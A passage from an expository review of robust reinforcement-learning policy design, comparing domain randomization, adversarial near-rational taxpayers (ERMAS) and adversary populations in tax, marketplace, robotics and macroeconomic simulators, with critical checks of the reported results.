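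The distinction makes no difference for a planner that sets one fixed rate and maximizes only average revenue. It matters if the planner must guard against bad outcomes or can learn from what it observes. It can also matter when welfare is not a simple sum, such as equality multiplied by productivity, or when people affect each other through prices.

Existing tax simulators mostly vary individuals. In TaxAI, households differ in their starting wealth and in their productivity, which fluctuates at random and occasionally jumps to a "super-star" level. The government observes the wage rate and the average wealth, income and productivity of the richest 10 per cent and the poorest half. Evans and colleagues based their tax experiment on TaxAI, and their planner achieved much higher welfare than an economy without taxes, with households working and saving less and consuming more. But throughout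 training, every household had the same utility function, log c − h^(1+ζ)/(1+ζ), where ζ plays the role of γ. A government therefore can't learn from the experiment how the taxes would perform if people disliked work more than it had assumed.

ADAGE includes a tax planner, agents that respond to sampled preferences, and a fitted distribution of rationality, but each appears in a separate experiment. None of ADAGE, TaxAI, or the two leader-follower studies trains a planner on preferences sampled for a whole population.

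The same distinction would apply to a simulator in which language models play the people. A designer can easily give each simulated person a different written description that specifies age, job and attitude to risk. But if one language model plays all of them, the whole population shares that model's tendencies, which never change during training. To randomize those tendencies, the designer would have to switch between models or change an instruction that all the simulated people receive.

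### One rule for two kinds of seller

The closest test of shared draws varies costs instead of preferences. Gerstgrasser and colleagues simulated an online retail marketplace where two sellers repeatedly post prices and the platform decides which sellers to display. The sellers set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that can learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. Both sellers have the same cost per unit, either 1.0 or 1.5 with equal probability, which they know but the platform doesn't.

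The platform commits to a rule that specifies which sellers it will display for each pair of prices. The simulation then trains the sellers under that rule once at each possible cost and averages the resulting consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get from their purchases minus what they pay. Because there are only two possible costs, the program can calculate the expected surplus exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

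The best fixed price cap, 1.55, gave a surplus of 0.643. A much lower cap would leave high-cost sellers without a profitable price. Learned rules averaged a surplus of 0.697, 8.4 per cent better, although five of the 25 training runs ended with a lower surplus than the fixed cap. A hand-designed rule that favours the cheaper seller within certain bounds scored 0.736, above the learned rules' mean but slightly below their median of 0.743.

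Under one of the best learned rules, which scored 0.755, sellers settled at a price of 1.31 when their cost was low and 1.55 when it was high. When the cost is low and both charge 1.31, a seller that raises its price is no longer shown to buyers and earns nothing, and one that lowers it loses more from the lower price than it gains from extra sales. The platform gets a suitable price at either cost without having to know the sellers' cost. A tax schedule with several brackets has some of this flexibility, because people with different preferences choose different incomes and so face different rates.

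Some of the learned rule's advantage may be overfitting. It matches the hand-designed rule when prices are equal and differs only at 70 pairs of unequal prices, which affect what the sellers earn while they are still experimenting. Low-cost sellers settled at 1.31 in all 25 test runs with the learned rule, compared with 20 of 25 with the hand-designed rule. Gerstgrasser and colleagues randomized the cost but not the learning algorithm, so they leave open whether this advantage would survive if the sellers learned in another way.

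### Planners that infer the population's type

A planner with memory can work out which population it faces. In a run of ten tax years, one of the same two elasticities is drawn at the start and applies to everyone throughout. The planner sets the rate at 0.705 in the first year, infers the elasticity from whether revenue is 0.552 or 0.208, and then sets the best rate for that elasticity, 0.833 or 0.50 respectively. Revenue averages 0.413 a year, compared with 0.380 for the best fixed rate and 0.416 for a planner that knew the elasticity from the start. Random income shocks would slow this learning, but the average revenue lost per year by not knowing the elasticity at the start would still shrink as the run got longer.

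*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for domain randomization in general. When the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the average shortfall per step from the best policy can tend to zero as episodes get longer. This result depends on the controller having memory.

At that point randomization has no downside, but it no longer provides robustness either. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the hidden parameter changes after the controller has inferred it. A controller trained on parameters that stay fixed within each episode learns to become increasingly confident in its estimate. In the paper's first example, an investor faces returns that are high on average and then turn negative. The investor trained on fixed draws is slow to sell because old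 observations still count heavily in its estimate. One trained on drifting returns makes less money before the change but recovers much faster afterward.

Their remedy is to redraw the parameter occasionally during an episode. They tested it on hedging, in which a bank has promised a payment that depends on a future share price and trades the shares to offset its risk. The unknown parameter is the price's volatility. One controller trained with a single draw of volatility per episode. The other trained with a 1 per cent chance of a new draw on each trading day, so the volatility never changed in about half of the 64-day trading periods.

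In the simulators used for training, the two controllers' scores differed by less than half a per cent. The differences were much larger when Mueller and colleagues deliberately changed volatility between the observation and trading periods. Redrawing lowered the risk score from 16.42 to 14.94 in the case most favourable to it, and raised the score from 5.42 to 5.93 in the least favourable. Average performance in the training simulator is therefore a poor guide to robustness to change, which a designer has to test separately. Redrawing every day is too frequent, because the simulated prices no longer behave like those of the original model and performance suffers when volatility is constant.

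They then tested the controllers on ten types of contract, using prices of large American companies from 2016 to 2025. The controller trained with redraws had the lowest risk on six. On the other four, all the methods did about equally well, with the single-draw controller slightly ahead. In the 10% of periods when volatility changed most, a textbook formula using a moving average of recent volatility beat the single-draw controller on five contracts.

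These results assume that the controller can't influence what it observes, which is reasonable for a trader who is small relative to the market. But a tax planner affects the incomes it learns from, so it can experiment by varying the tax rate. At a rate of 10 per cent, the two populations in the example pay 0.098 and 0.090, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, whereas at 70.5 per cent the difference is obvious.

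Giving the planner memory also gives taxpayers a chance to mislead it. If people with an elasticity of 0.2 earned as little in the first year as people with an elasticity of 1 would, the planner would tax them at 50 per cent afterwards rather than 83 per cent. One household among 10,000 has almost no reason to try this, because its income barely changes the total. One of the AI Economist's four builders, or one of two sellers, has much more influence. Agents trained only on tax schedules fixed in advance would never learn to do this, so a designer who wants a planner with memory should also train the agents on tax rules that react to what they earn.

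## A tax planner trained against the worst near-rational taxpayers

Domain randomization prepares a planner for the kinds of people the programmer thought to include. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid needing such a list by letting their simulated taxpayers behave in any way that lowers welfare, as long as none of them could gain much by behaving differently. They first circulated the method as ERMAS (Epsilon-Robust Multi-Agent Simulation) and presented the final version at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2023. Their main test used the AI Economist's four-builder economy and measured welfare as equality times productivity.

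### One tax, several stable outcomes

Even fully rational people can respond to the same policy in more than one way. Suppose two people each owe 30 coins in tax. The tax office can investigate only one of them, and it always picks an evader if there is one. An evader who is caught pays the 30 coins plus a fine of 10. If both people report their income, the office collects 60 coins, and neither gains by evading alone, which would cost 40 instead of 30. If both evade, each has an even chance of being caught, so evading costs 20 on average, while reporting would cost 30. The office then collects only 40. Both outcomes are stable, so a planner whose simulation settled on honest reporting would learn nothing about the outcome where both evade.

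Each of these outcomes is a Nash equilibrium, in which people choose independently and nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Zhao and colleagues use a broader concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which also allows people to coordinate. Suppose a newspaper predicts each year, with equal probability, that the tax office will or won't be busy, and both people evade when it predicts a busy year. Each then pays 25 coins on average. Someone who decided in advance to ignore the newspaper would pay 30 on average, whether they always reported or always evaded. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the office collects an average of 50 coins a year.

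In general, let a be everyone's actions, drawn together from some probability distribution, and let a₋ᵢ be the actions of everyone except person i. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)]

for every person i and every fixed action a′ that the person could take instead. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, so a policy that does well in the worst coarse correlated equilibrium does at least as well in the worst Nash equilibrium.

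### Allowing for small mistakes

Real people rarely optimize perfectly, so Zhao and colleagues relax the condition to

E[uᵢ(a)] + ε ≥ E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)].

The uncertainty set contains all behaviour in which nobody could gain more than ε by deviating, and the planner looks for the maxmin policy, the one with the best worst-case outcome over this set. When ε is zero, everyone is fully rational. In the evasion example, an ε of 10 would also admit the outcome in which one person evades and the other reports, since either could save 10 coins by switching.

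*Learning Adversarially Robust Policies in Multi-Agent Games*, a preprint by Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2022), uses a small game to show why small mistakes matter. A leader chooses between two policies, and a follower responds. Under policy T, the leader gets 100 if the follower makes its best response and 50 if it doesn't, although the follower loses only one unit by the mistake. Under policy B, the leader gets 99 whatever the follower does. A leader who is certain that the follower is rational chooses T to gain one unit, while one who allows for an ε of 1 chooses B, giving up 1 to avoid the risk of losing 50.

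Zhao and colleagues prove that in some games, the leader loses a fixed amount no matter how slightly the follower misperceives the leader's policy. This can happen when the follower is almost indifferent between two responses that the leader values very differently.

They argue that the relaxed set covers three departures from the nominal model:

- Imperfect optimization fits the definition directly. Someone who falls short of their best available utility by up to γ has a deviation gain of up to γ.
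- Misjudged preferences look like mistakes to the planner. If its estimate of a person's utility is off by at most γ for every outcome, it may undervalue what the person chose by γ and overvalue the alternative by γ. A perfectly sensible choice can then appear to have a deviation gain of up to 2γ.
- Far-sighted people may accept a loss now for a later advantage, for example by earning less this year so that the planner lowers next year's tax rate. The value they place on the future limits how large this apparent mistake can be.

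The paper combines these by setting ε to the largest of M/(1−δ), γₛ and 2γₚ. Here M is the largest absolute value of a person's utility, δ is the discount factor of a far-sighted person, γₛ is the error in the planner's estimate of preferences and γₚ is the shortfall from imperfect optimization. The factor of two seems to belong with γₛ instead, both by the argument above and because the proof in the preprint pairs an ε-equilibrium with utility errors of up to ε/2. When the same person has unexpected preferences and optimizes imperfectly, the two effects should also be added, which gives 2γₛ + γₚ.

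The bound for far-sighted people is too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.9, ε would have to be ten times M. No change in behaviour can gain more than 2M, so the set would contain every possible behaviour.

Covering large errors in the assumed preferences also takes a larger ε than the 30 used in the tax experiment. Suppose the planner is trained with risk aversion, η, set to 0.23 when the true value is 0.11. For someone who could end up with between 0 and 500 coins, the AI Economist's formula then understates utility by up to about 128 units. If ε counts utility over a whole run, the planner would need an ε of about 128 to be sure of covering this person's behaviour. With a smaller ε, it would take an experiment to find out whether the planner still performs well.

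### Why the worst equilibrium is hard to find

A computer can find some coarse correlated equilibrium quickly, but finding the one that is worst for the planner is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions, and ten taxpayers with ten options each have ten billion combinations. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett showing that, for some objectives, it is NP-hard even to find an equilibrium that is any worse for the planner than the best one.

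Zhao and colleagues show that the problem is easier in smooth games, where selfish behaviour can only do limited damage. Let cᵢ be person i's cost and C the total cost. Let x be what people do now and x* any other plan. A game is smooth if there are fixed numbers p and q, with q below 1, such that

Σ cᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ p·C(x*) + q·C(x).

The left side adds up the cost each person would face if they alone switched to their part of x*. In equilibrium nobody gains from such a switch, so C(x) is no larger than the left side, and therefore C(x) ≤ p/(1−q) · C(x*). The ratio ρ = p/(1−q), called the robust price of anarchy, limits how much worse any equilibrium can be than the best plan.

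To find harmful equilibria, Zhao and colleagues construct an artificial game whose players have lower costs when the planner is worse off and when they have less to gain by deviating, and let simple learning algorithms play it. Because this game inherits its smoothness from the original, the learners' average behaviour gives an equilibrium that does at least 1/ρ of the greatest possible harm, minus a small error. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of players and actions, the required precision and ρ.

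In linear congestion games, such as those where the delay on each road grows in proportion to its traffic, 1/ρ is 0.4. If the worst equilibrium would do the planner 100 units of harm, the algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does about 40 or more. A planner trained against this equilibrium could still face one two and a half times as harmful.

The tax experiment lacks even this guarantee. Zhao and colleagues don't show that the AI Economist's economy is smooth, and they replace the learners in the proof with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm because the originals would be too slow.

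### How the adversarial taxpayers learn

Each simulated taxpayer in the practical version of the algorithm maximizes

(k·u − W) / (1 + k),

where u is its own utility, W is the planner's welfare measure and k is a multiplier. A taxpayer with a very large k is selfish in the ordinary way, and one with k = 0 only wants to lower welfare. In the tax experiment k starts at 20, which puts 95 per cent of the weight on the taxpayer's own utility. Training then repeats these steps:

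1. The program copies the taxpayers' networks and lets the copies practise for a short time on their own utility alone. The improvement in their reward is an estimate of the deviation gain.
2. If a taxpayer's estimated gain is above ε, the program raises its k, which makes it more selfish. If the gain is below ε, the program lowers k, which makes the taxpayer more harmful.
3. The taxpayers train on the mixed reward, while the planner trains more slowly on welfare.

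The published update rule, k ← k − α(r − ε), does the opposite of step 2. Here r is the estimated gain and α is a small step size. The rule would lower k for a taxpayer with a gain of 40 and an ε of 30, so the taxpayer would put more weight on harming the planner and its gain would tend to grow further. Changing the first minus sign to a plus would correct this. Zhao and colleagues derive the rule from an optimization problem that contains the same reversal.

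The printed values of ε are also puzzling. The results table lists −30 for the tax experiment, but the appendix to the 2022 preprint gives the chosen value as 30. Both the minus sign in the rule and the negative ε would make sense if the program recorded gains as negative numbers. A gain of 40 would then count as −40, and the printed rule would correctly raise k. But this doesn't fit the matrix-game experiments, which used ε values of −10 and 50, because there a larger ε is supposed to allow more harmful behaviour.

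Step 1 can also misestimate the deviation gain, which is what one person could gain if everyone else carried on as before. In ERMAS, one taxpayer practised at a time, but in the later pseudocode all the copies practise together, so the estimate also includes the effects of changes in other people's behaviour. For example, if everyone competes harder for the same wood, all of them may earn less, even though each could have gained by competing harder alone. The practice is also short, so it may miss better strategies that take longer to learn.

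Zhao and colleagues tested whether the program needs to adjust k. In a simple two-player game, they fixed k at various values, and none of these produced the harmful near-equilibria that the players reached when k could change. However, the adjustment takes more computing power. Adversarial training ran on 95 processors, compared with 15 for ordinary training.

### Tests in small games

They first used the algorithm in a game in which two players move around a 4 by 4 grid and collect rewards that depend on both their positions. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, where each player's selfishness leaves both worse off. A third party, called the gambler, takes no actions but receives a high reward when the players are at this equilibrium. Ordinary training led the players there. With a larger ε, the adversarial players moved away from it and lowered the gambler's reward. Their own deviation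 gains also rose with ε, as intended.

In a larger version, the gambler is also a player and faces three opponents. Each player has seven positions, and the payoffs are random. Zhao and colleagues trained gamblers against several kinds of opponent and tested each gambler against five kinds. Hostile opponents maximize their own reward minus Q times the gambler's reward, and risk-averse opponents have a concave utility function with parameter η.

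| Gambler trained against | Original opponents | Hostile, Q = 0.25 | Hostile, Q = 1 | Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | Risk-averse, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original opponents | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| hostile, Q = 0.25 | 143 | 65 | −191 | 236 | 292 |
| hostile, Q = 1 | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| risk-averse, η = 0.05 | −20 | −112 | −222 | 404 | 464 |
| risk-averse, η = 0.2 | −53 | −150 | −283 | 465 | 358 |
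| the algorithm's adversaries, ε = −10 | 227 | 49 | −137 | 265 | 292 |
| the algorithm's adversaries, ε = 50 | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

The gambler trained with ε = 50 had the best score against one kind of opponent and was within the standard errors of the best against the other four. No gambler trained against only one kind of opponent did well against all five.

This is less impressive because the hostile opponents have the same form as the adversaries used in training. Maximizing k·u − W is the same as maximizing u − W/k, so an opponent with Q = 0.25 is an adversary with k = 4. Those two columns therefore test the gambler on behaviour close to what it trained on.

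The scores against the original opponents are also odd, because a gambler trained against exactly these opponents scored 104, less than half as much as the robust gamblers. If training had worked well, it should have been hard to beat. Zhao and colleagues say that gamblers generally do better against the kind of opponent they trained against, but among the five trained on a single kind, this was true in only two of the five columns. Some of the robust gamblers' lead may therefore exist because ordinary training failed to find good strategies, rather than because of robustness. The standard errors against the original opponents are also large, at 50 for the ordinary gambler and 81 for the robust one with ε = 50.

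### Results of the tax experiment

In the AI Economist's economy, Zhao and colleagues trained the robust planner and an ordinary planner on builders with η = 0.23 and an entropy bonus of 0.025, which makes the builders' choices slightly random. They then measured welfare with builders who had a different η or a much larger entropy bonus, labelled "noise" below. They also tested five more ordinary planners, each trained on one of these other populations, and three simple policies: no taxes, the 2018 United States federal income tax rates, and taxes set by the Saez formula. The last column gives the largest designer's regret for each policy, calculated by comparing its score in each of the other columns with the best score in that column.

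| Tax policy | η = 0.23 | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 2.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 | 156 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 | 51 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 | 86 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 | 37 |
| Ordinary planner | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 | 66 |
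| Trained on η = 0.11 | 253 | 683 | 506 | 140 | 255 | 129 | 133 |
| Trained on η = 0.19 | 308 | 665 | 543 | 82 | 256 | 131 | 107 |
| Trained on η = 0.27 | 339 | 603 | 477 | 137 | 266 | 129 | 80 |
| Trained on noise 0.25 | 324 | 625 | 501 | 121 | 263 | 128 | 68 |
| Trained on noise 2.5 | 104 | 636 | 246 | 49 | 251 | 135 | 297 |

The ordinary planner did best on the population it was trained on, but when η rose from 0.23 to 0.27 it scored only 123, well below the 162 that the builders achieved with no taxes. By the rough calculation used earlier, even this small increase in η would make the least skilled builder stop building at about 320 coins instead of 880.

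Other mismatches were worse. On the original population, the planner trained on the noisiest builders scored 104, less than a third of the score without taxes. Planners trained on η = 0.11 and η = 0.19 also did worse than no taxes.

The robust planner avoided failures of this size. On the original population it scored 375, about 3 per cent below the ordinary planner's 386. At η = 0.27 it scored 164, a third more than the ordinary planner but hardly better than no taxes. The Saez formula scored 189, the highest of all the policies. It calculates tax rates from observed incomes and an elasticity, so it may be less able to specialize in one population. At η = 0.11, however, it scored 597, below the robust planner's 646 and the federal rates' 637.

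The planner trained on η = 0.27 scored only 137 on its own population, worse than no taxes, even though it had exactly the right behavioural model. Misjudged preferences therefore can't fully explain the learned planners' poor results there. Reinforcement learning must also have failed to find good policies, since the Saez taxes did better.

Whether the robust planner is best overall depends on the criterion. It has the highest average score over the six populations, 349, compared with 341 for both the ordinary planner and the Saez formula. Its maximum regret is also the lowest, at 37, ahead of the federal rates at 51. But if regret is measured as a percentage of the best score, the Saez formula does slightly better, with a maximum of 12.6 per cent compared with 13.2 per cent for the robust planner.

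### Checking the claims

According to the table's caption, the robust planner performs "within standard error of top-1 on all agent types", but the scores support this only for the original population, where the robust planner's 375 ± 9 and the best score of 386 ± 2 just touch at 384. In the other five columns, the ranges don't overlap. At η = 0.11, for example, the robust planner scored 646 ± 6 and the best planner 683 ± 7. The stars that mark the top scores are consistent with this, since the robust planner has one only in the first column. The caption for the matrix game correctly makes the same claim about the gambler trained with ε = 50.

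Zhao and colleagues also write that their algorithm consistently outperforms or ties both the AI Economist and the baseline taxes. This is closer to the truth, but the Saez formula clearly beats their algorithm at η = 0.27, and the federal rates are slightly ahead of it at a noise level of 0.25.

According to the abstract, the learned tax policy improves welfare by 15 per cent, even with unfamiliar taxpayers. That figure matches the robust planner's gain over no taxes on the original population, where it scored 375 against 326. The ordinary planner gained 18 per cent over no taxes on that population, and the Saez formula gained 17 per cent. On the five unfamiliar populations, the robust planner's gain over no taxes ranged from 1 per cent at η = 0.27 to 23 per cent at η = 0.11. The 15 per cent therefore measures the benefit of taxing this economy at all, not the benefit of adversarial training.

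The selection of results also favours the robust planner. According to the preprint's appendix, Zhao and colleagues trained nine models with each method and discarded the six lowest-scoring evaluation runs because runs may fail to stabilize. Each score is therefore the average of the best three, which would be about one standard deviation above the average of all nine if scores followed a normal distribution. The small standard errors measure the spread among only those three runs, so they understate how much results vary between training runs. A government that trained a single planner might not get one as good as the best three.

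The robust planner went through an earlier round of selection because its adversary sometimes failed to converge. Zhao and colleagues trained 15 models and kept the nine that did best in a separate validation economy, which they also used to choose ε from five candidates. The builders in that economy had an η of 0.27, the same value as in one of the test columns.

This matters because most of the robust planner's advantage over the ordinary one is in that column, η = 0.27, where it leads by 41 points. Across the other five columns, it leads by 18 and 2 points in two and trails by 11, 1 and 1 in the rest, an average lead of 1.4 points on scores that average about 385. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary planners fail on unfamiliar taxpayers, but much weaker evidence that adversarial training prevents such failures when the designer doesn't know in advance which taxpayers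 to check.

A comparison with domain randomization would have helped separate the effects of adversarial training from those of variety alone. Neither the preprint's results nor the published ones include a planner trained on a mixture of populations, for example with η drawn between 0.11 and 0.27. Such a planner would probably take less compute to train, because it would not need the extra training used to estimate deviation gains, and it might perform as well.

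The test taxpayers are simulated too. They learn with the same algorithm and in the same grid world as the training population, and differ from it only in η or in how random their choices are. So none of them makes the systematic mistakes that real taxpayers might make.

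## A macroeconomic simulator with adversaries built into training

Zhao and colleagues made the taxpayers the planner's opponents. An older method from robotics uses a separate program, added only to disturb the system while the controller learns to cope. In 2025, Akash Agrawal and colleagues applied adversarial training of this general kind to a model of a whole economy.

### One controller and one opponent

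*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect on a robot is the same as a push against its feet. A designer who can't list every way the simulator might be wrong can therefore train the robot to withstand pushes.

Their method trains two networks. The protagonist controls the robot, and the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of its body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, which makes the game zero-sum:

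max over π, min over ν, of E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t, d_t) ],

where π is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, s_t is the state of the robot at time t, a_t is the protagonist's action, d_t is the disturbance, r is the protagonist's reward and γ is the discount factor. Training alternates between the two:

1. The program freezes the adversary and trains the protagonist against it for a fixed number of rounds.
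2. It then freezes the protagonist and trains the adversary for a fixed number of rounds.
3. It repeats both steps until the policies settle.

The designer controls the adversary's strength by limiting its force. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. As the limit rises, the protagonist trains on worse runs, much as it would under EPOpt with a smaller ε. If the adversary is too strong, training becomes unstable, and in the extreme the protagonist can never succeed.

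Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, with 50 training runs for each. When they changed the robots' mass and friction, the adversarially trained controllers generally kept more of their reward than ordinary ones. On four of the robots, they also scored higher in the unchanged simulator. The adversary must therefore have made training itself more effective, as well as making the controllers more robust, perhaps by exposing the protagonist to difficult situations. Ordinary training aims for the best policy in the unchanged simulator, and if it had found that policy, no other controller could have scored higher there. More effective training may also explain some of the advantage under changed conditions.

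### Why one adversary may not be enough

Suppose a central bank wants to keep spending at a target, and an adversary can push spending up or down by one unit. The bank must choose an offset x before it knows the direction. If the push is d, the bank's loss is (d − x)². If the adversary always pushes up, the bank learns to set x = 1 and has zero loss. If the bank keeps that offset, its loss is 1 when the adversary disappears and 4 when a new adversary pushes down.

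Alternating training produces the same kind of endless cycle as in Sniedovich's payoff table. The bank keeps switching between x = 1 and x = −1 and never settles on the maxmin choice, x = 0, which would limit its loss to 1.

Two adversaries can solve this problem. If one pushes upward and the other downward, and the bank faces each half the time, its average loss is 1 + x², which is lowest at x = 0. If both begin by pushing upward, the bank moves towards x = 1, and the first adversary to switch to pushing downward gains.

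Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues make the same argument in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, with the example of a robot walking in wind that may blow from the north or the south. A typical adversary network outputs either a definite force or a force with random noise around it. The robot can lean against the definite force, and the noise roughly cancels out as the robot walks, so neither teaches it that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

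Their remedy is a population of adversaries. Before each run, the program randomly picks one, which adds its own commands to the robot's. The adversary's commands can be at most a quarter as large as the robot's. Each adversary learns only from the runs it took part in. The reward doesn't encourage the adversaries to differ, so their variety comes from their random starting points and the randomness of training.

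Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether controllers were robust to unfamiliar opponents by swapping adversaries between separate training runs. Controllers trained against a single adversary did well against it but far worse against those from other runs, while training against three generally produced controllers that held up against all of them. A high score at the end of adversarial training can therefore be misleading, because it measures performance against the one opponent the controller has learned to beat.

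They then tested the controllers in altered simulators. In the "uniform" tests below, they changed the mass of the robot's torso and scaled all friction by the same factor. In the "mixed" tests, they gave some surfaces the highest friction from the uniform tests and others the lowest. The scores are average rewards over ten training runs.

| Robot and test | No adversary | Domain randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
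|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, uniform | 1182 | 2662 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper, mixed | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-cheetah, uniform | 5659 | 3864 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant, uniform | 6336 | 6743 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
| Ant, mixed | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

The benefit of a population varies greatly between robots. Compared with a single adversary, it raised the hopper's scores by 71 to 86 per cent and the half-cheetah's by 6 to 13 per cent. For the ant, the gain was at most about 2 per cent, and five adversaries did no better than one on the mixed tests.

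A single adversary slightly lowered the hopper's score on the uniform tests, whereas Pinto and colleagues had found that one adversary helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto's adversaries pushed on carefully chosen parts of the robot. If so, knowing where a simulator is likely to be wrong is very useful, and an economist who adds an adversary to a model should think hard about what it can disturb.

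Domain randomization did best on the hopper and the ant, but it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the uniform tests used. Despite this advantage, it scored far below even ordinary training on the half-cheetah. The controller had learned to do well on slippery surfaces at the expense of others. Domain randomization aims for the highest average over its training range, so scoring below an ordinary controller on that average means that training failed to find a good policy. With a less slippery range of friction, domain randomization was the most robust method.

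On the mixed tests, the hopper's score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined up to the maximum of eleven. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population trained less, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found that robustness in competitive games increased with the number of opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues also leave open whether one adversary with a source of randomness could replace the population. In the central bank example it could, by tossing a coin before each run to choose the direction of its push.

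### From robots to a whole economy

An agent-based model simulates individual people, firms and institutions, whose actions together produce the economy's totals. The AI Economist is a small model of this type. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* had already listed adversarial methods among the techniques that might make learned policies more robust.

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, explored several types of adversarial training in a macroeconomic model with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce fragile policies, with small changes in the model causing "noticeable drops in policy effectiveness". They report that adversarial training made policies resilient both to the shifts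 used in training and to types of shift not included in it. The paper won a best-paper award at a workshop of the 2025 AAAI conference.

The abstract gives no figures for the drops, the recovery or any performance lost on the unperturbed model. It therefore supports only the direction of the effect, which agrees with the results from robotics and from Zhao and colleagues' tax experiment. A government couldn't use it to judge whether the protection is worth any loss in performance.

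What the adversary can disturb matters as much as how strong it is. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024) describes a simulator with the same four kinds of agent, all of which can learn by reinforcement learning. Its households and firms differ from one another, and its designers chose the agents' parameters with reference to real quantities such as minimum and median wages in the United States. In a model like this, an adversary could act in several places:

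- It could add a small error to the tax rate or the interest rate, as Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries add to a robot's commands.
- It could distort the statistics that the policy designer observes, such as inflation.
- It could change a parameter of the economy, such as the productivity of firms.
- It could change how people respond to policy, for example by making households save more whenever taxes rise.

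Agrawal's CV says the fragile policies are sensitive to misspecified "environment parameters", and credits two adversarial training schemes with improving performance under seen and unseen shifts. This wording suggests changes to the model's parameters rather than to the rules by which people decide. The two can overlap, since a household's dislike of work is also a parameter. Even a change in productivity can alter behaviour if the households then retrain. If their networks stay frozen, the households keep using decision rules they learned in the old economy, and the test leaves out much of what real people would do.

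### When robustness carries over to new shifts

An extension of the central bank example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose the bank can now see the gap g between spending and its target, and it tries to remove a fraction k of the gap. The next gap is

(1 − bk)g + d,

where b measures how strongly people respond to the bank and d is an outside push of at most one unit. The bank's nominal model has b = 1. Against an adversary that controls d, the best choice is k = 1, which keeps the gap within one unit.

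This bank would also withstand many events that never occurred in training. A fall in exports or a sudden rise in saving would do no more harm than the adversary did, if it changed spending by at most one unit. The bank's designers could truthfully report that it was robust to unforeseen types of shift.

If people respond two and a half times as strongly as the bank assumed (b = 2.5), each correction reverses the gap and makes it 1.5 times as large, so the gaps grow without limit. A bank that planned for both values of b would choose a k of about 0.57, which keeps the gap within 1.75 units in either case. The price of robustness is 0.75 units, the increase in the worst gap under the nominal model (b = 1). Training against stronger pushes would never lead the bank to this policy, because k = 1 is the best choice for b = 1 however large the pushes are.

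Robustness sometimes carries over to a different type of disturbance. Vinitsky and colleagues trained robots against adversaries that could only add to the robots' commands, and they note that such adversaries may be unable to reproduce the changes in mass and friction used in the tests. Training against three adversaries still more than tripled the hopper's score on the mixed tests compared with ordinary training, but it raised the ant's by only 12.5 per cent. Carry-over therefore has to be measured for each system and each set of unseen shifts.

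A stringent test of an economic policy would give the simulated households different preferences or decision rules and let them adapt to the policy before measuring its performance. Zhao and colleagues did part of this when they scored their tax planners on builders with other values of η. A test in a macroeconomic model could go further, for example by replacing households that plan ahead with households that spend a fixed share of their income.

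### Work since 2025

There has been little direct follow-up. Agrawal's CV, which includes papers from 2026, lists no sequel. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning for macroeconomics, cites the workshop version. Related research has taken other approaches to the problem.

One approach is to improve the simulator. Because a powerful learning algorithm will exploit small errors in a simulator, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a zero-sum game between the simulator and an adversarial policy. The simulator then improves where policies could exploit it, even if its average prediction error is already small. An economic version would need evidence about how people respond to the policies that exploit the simulator. A government may not have this evidence, because often nobody has tried those policies.

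*Sim2Act* (2026) trains decision policies using simulators learned from historical data. It trains them to earn a high return and to remain stable when the simulator's predictions change within set limits. This protects against small errors in the simulator's forecasts, so it is most useful when the historical data cover the kind of policy being considered.

Someone still has to set limits on what the adversary may do. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025), which studies worst-case learning with many agents, describes the choice of these limits, called the uncertainty set, as an open challenge. Robotics engineers can base the limits on measured masses and friction, but economists have much less evidence about how differently households might behave under a tax that has never existed.

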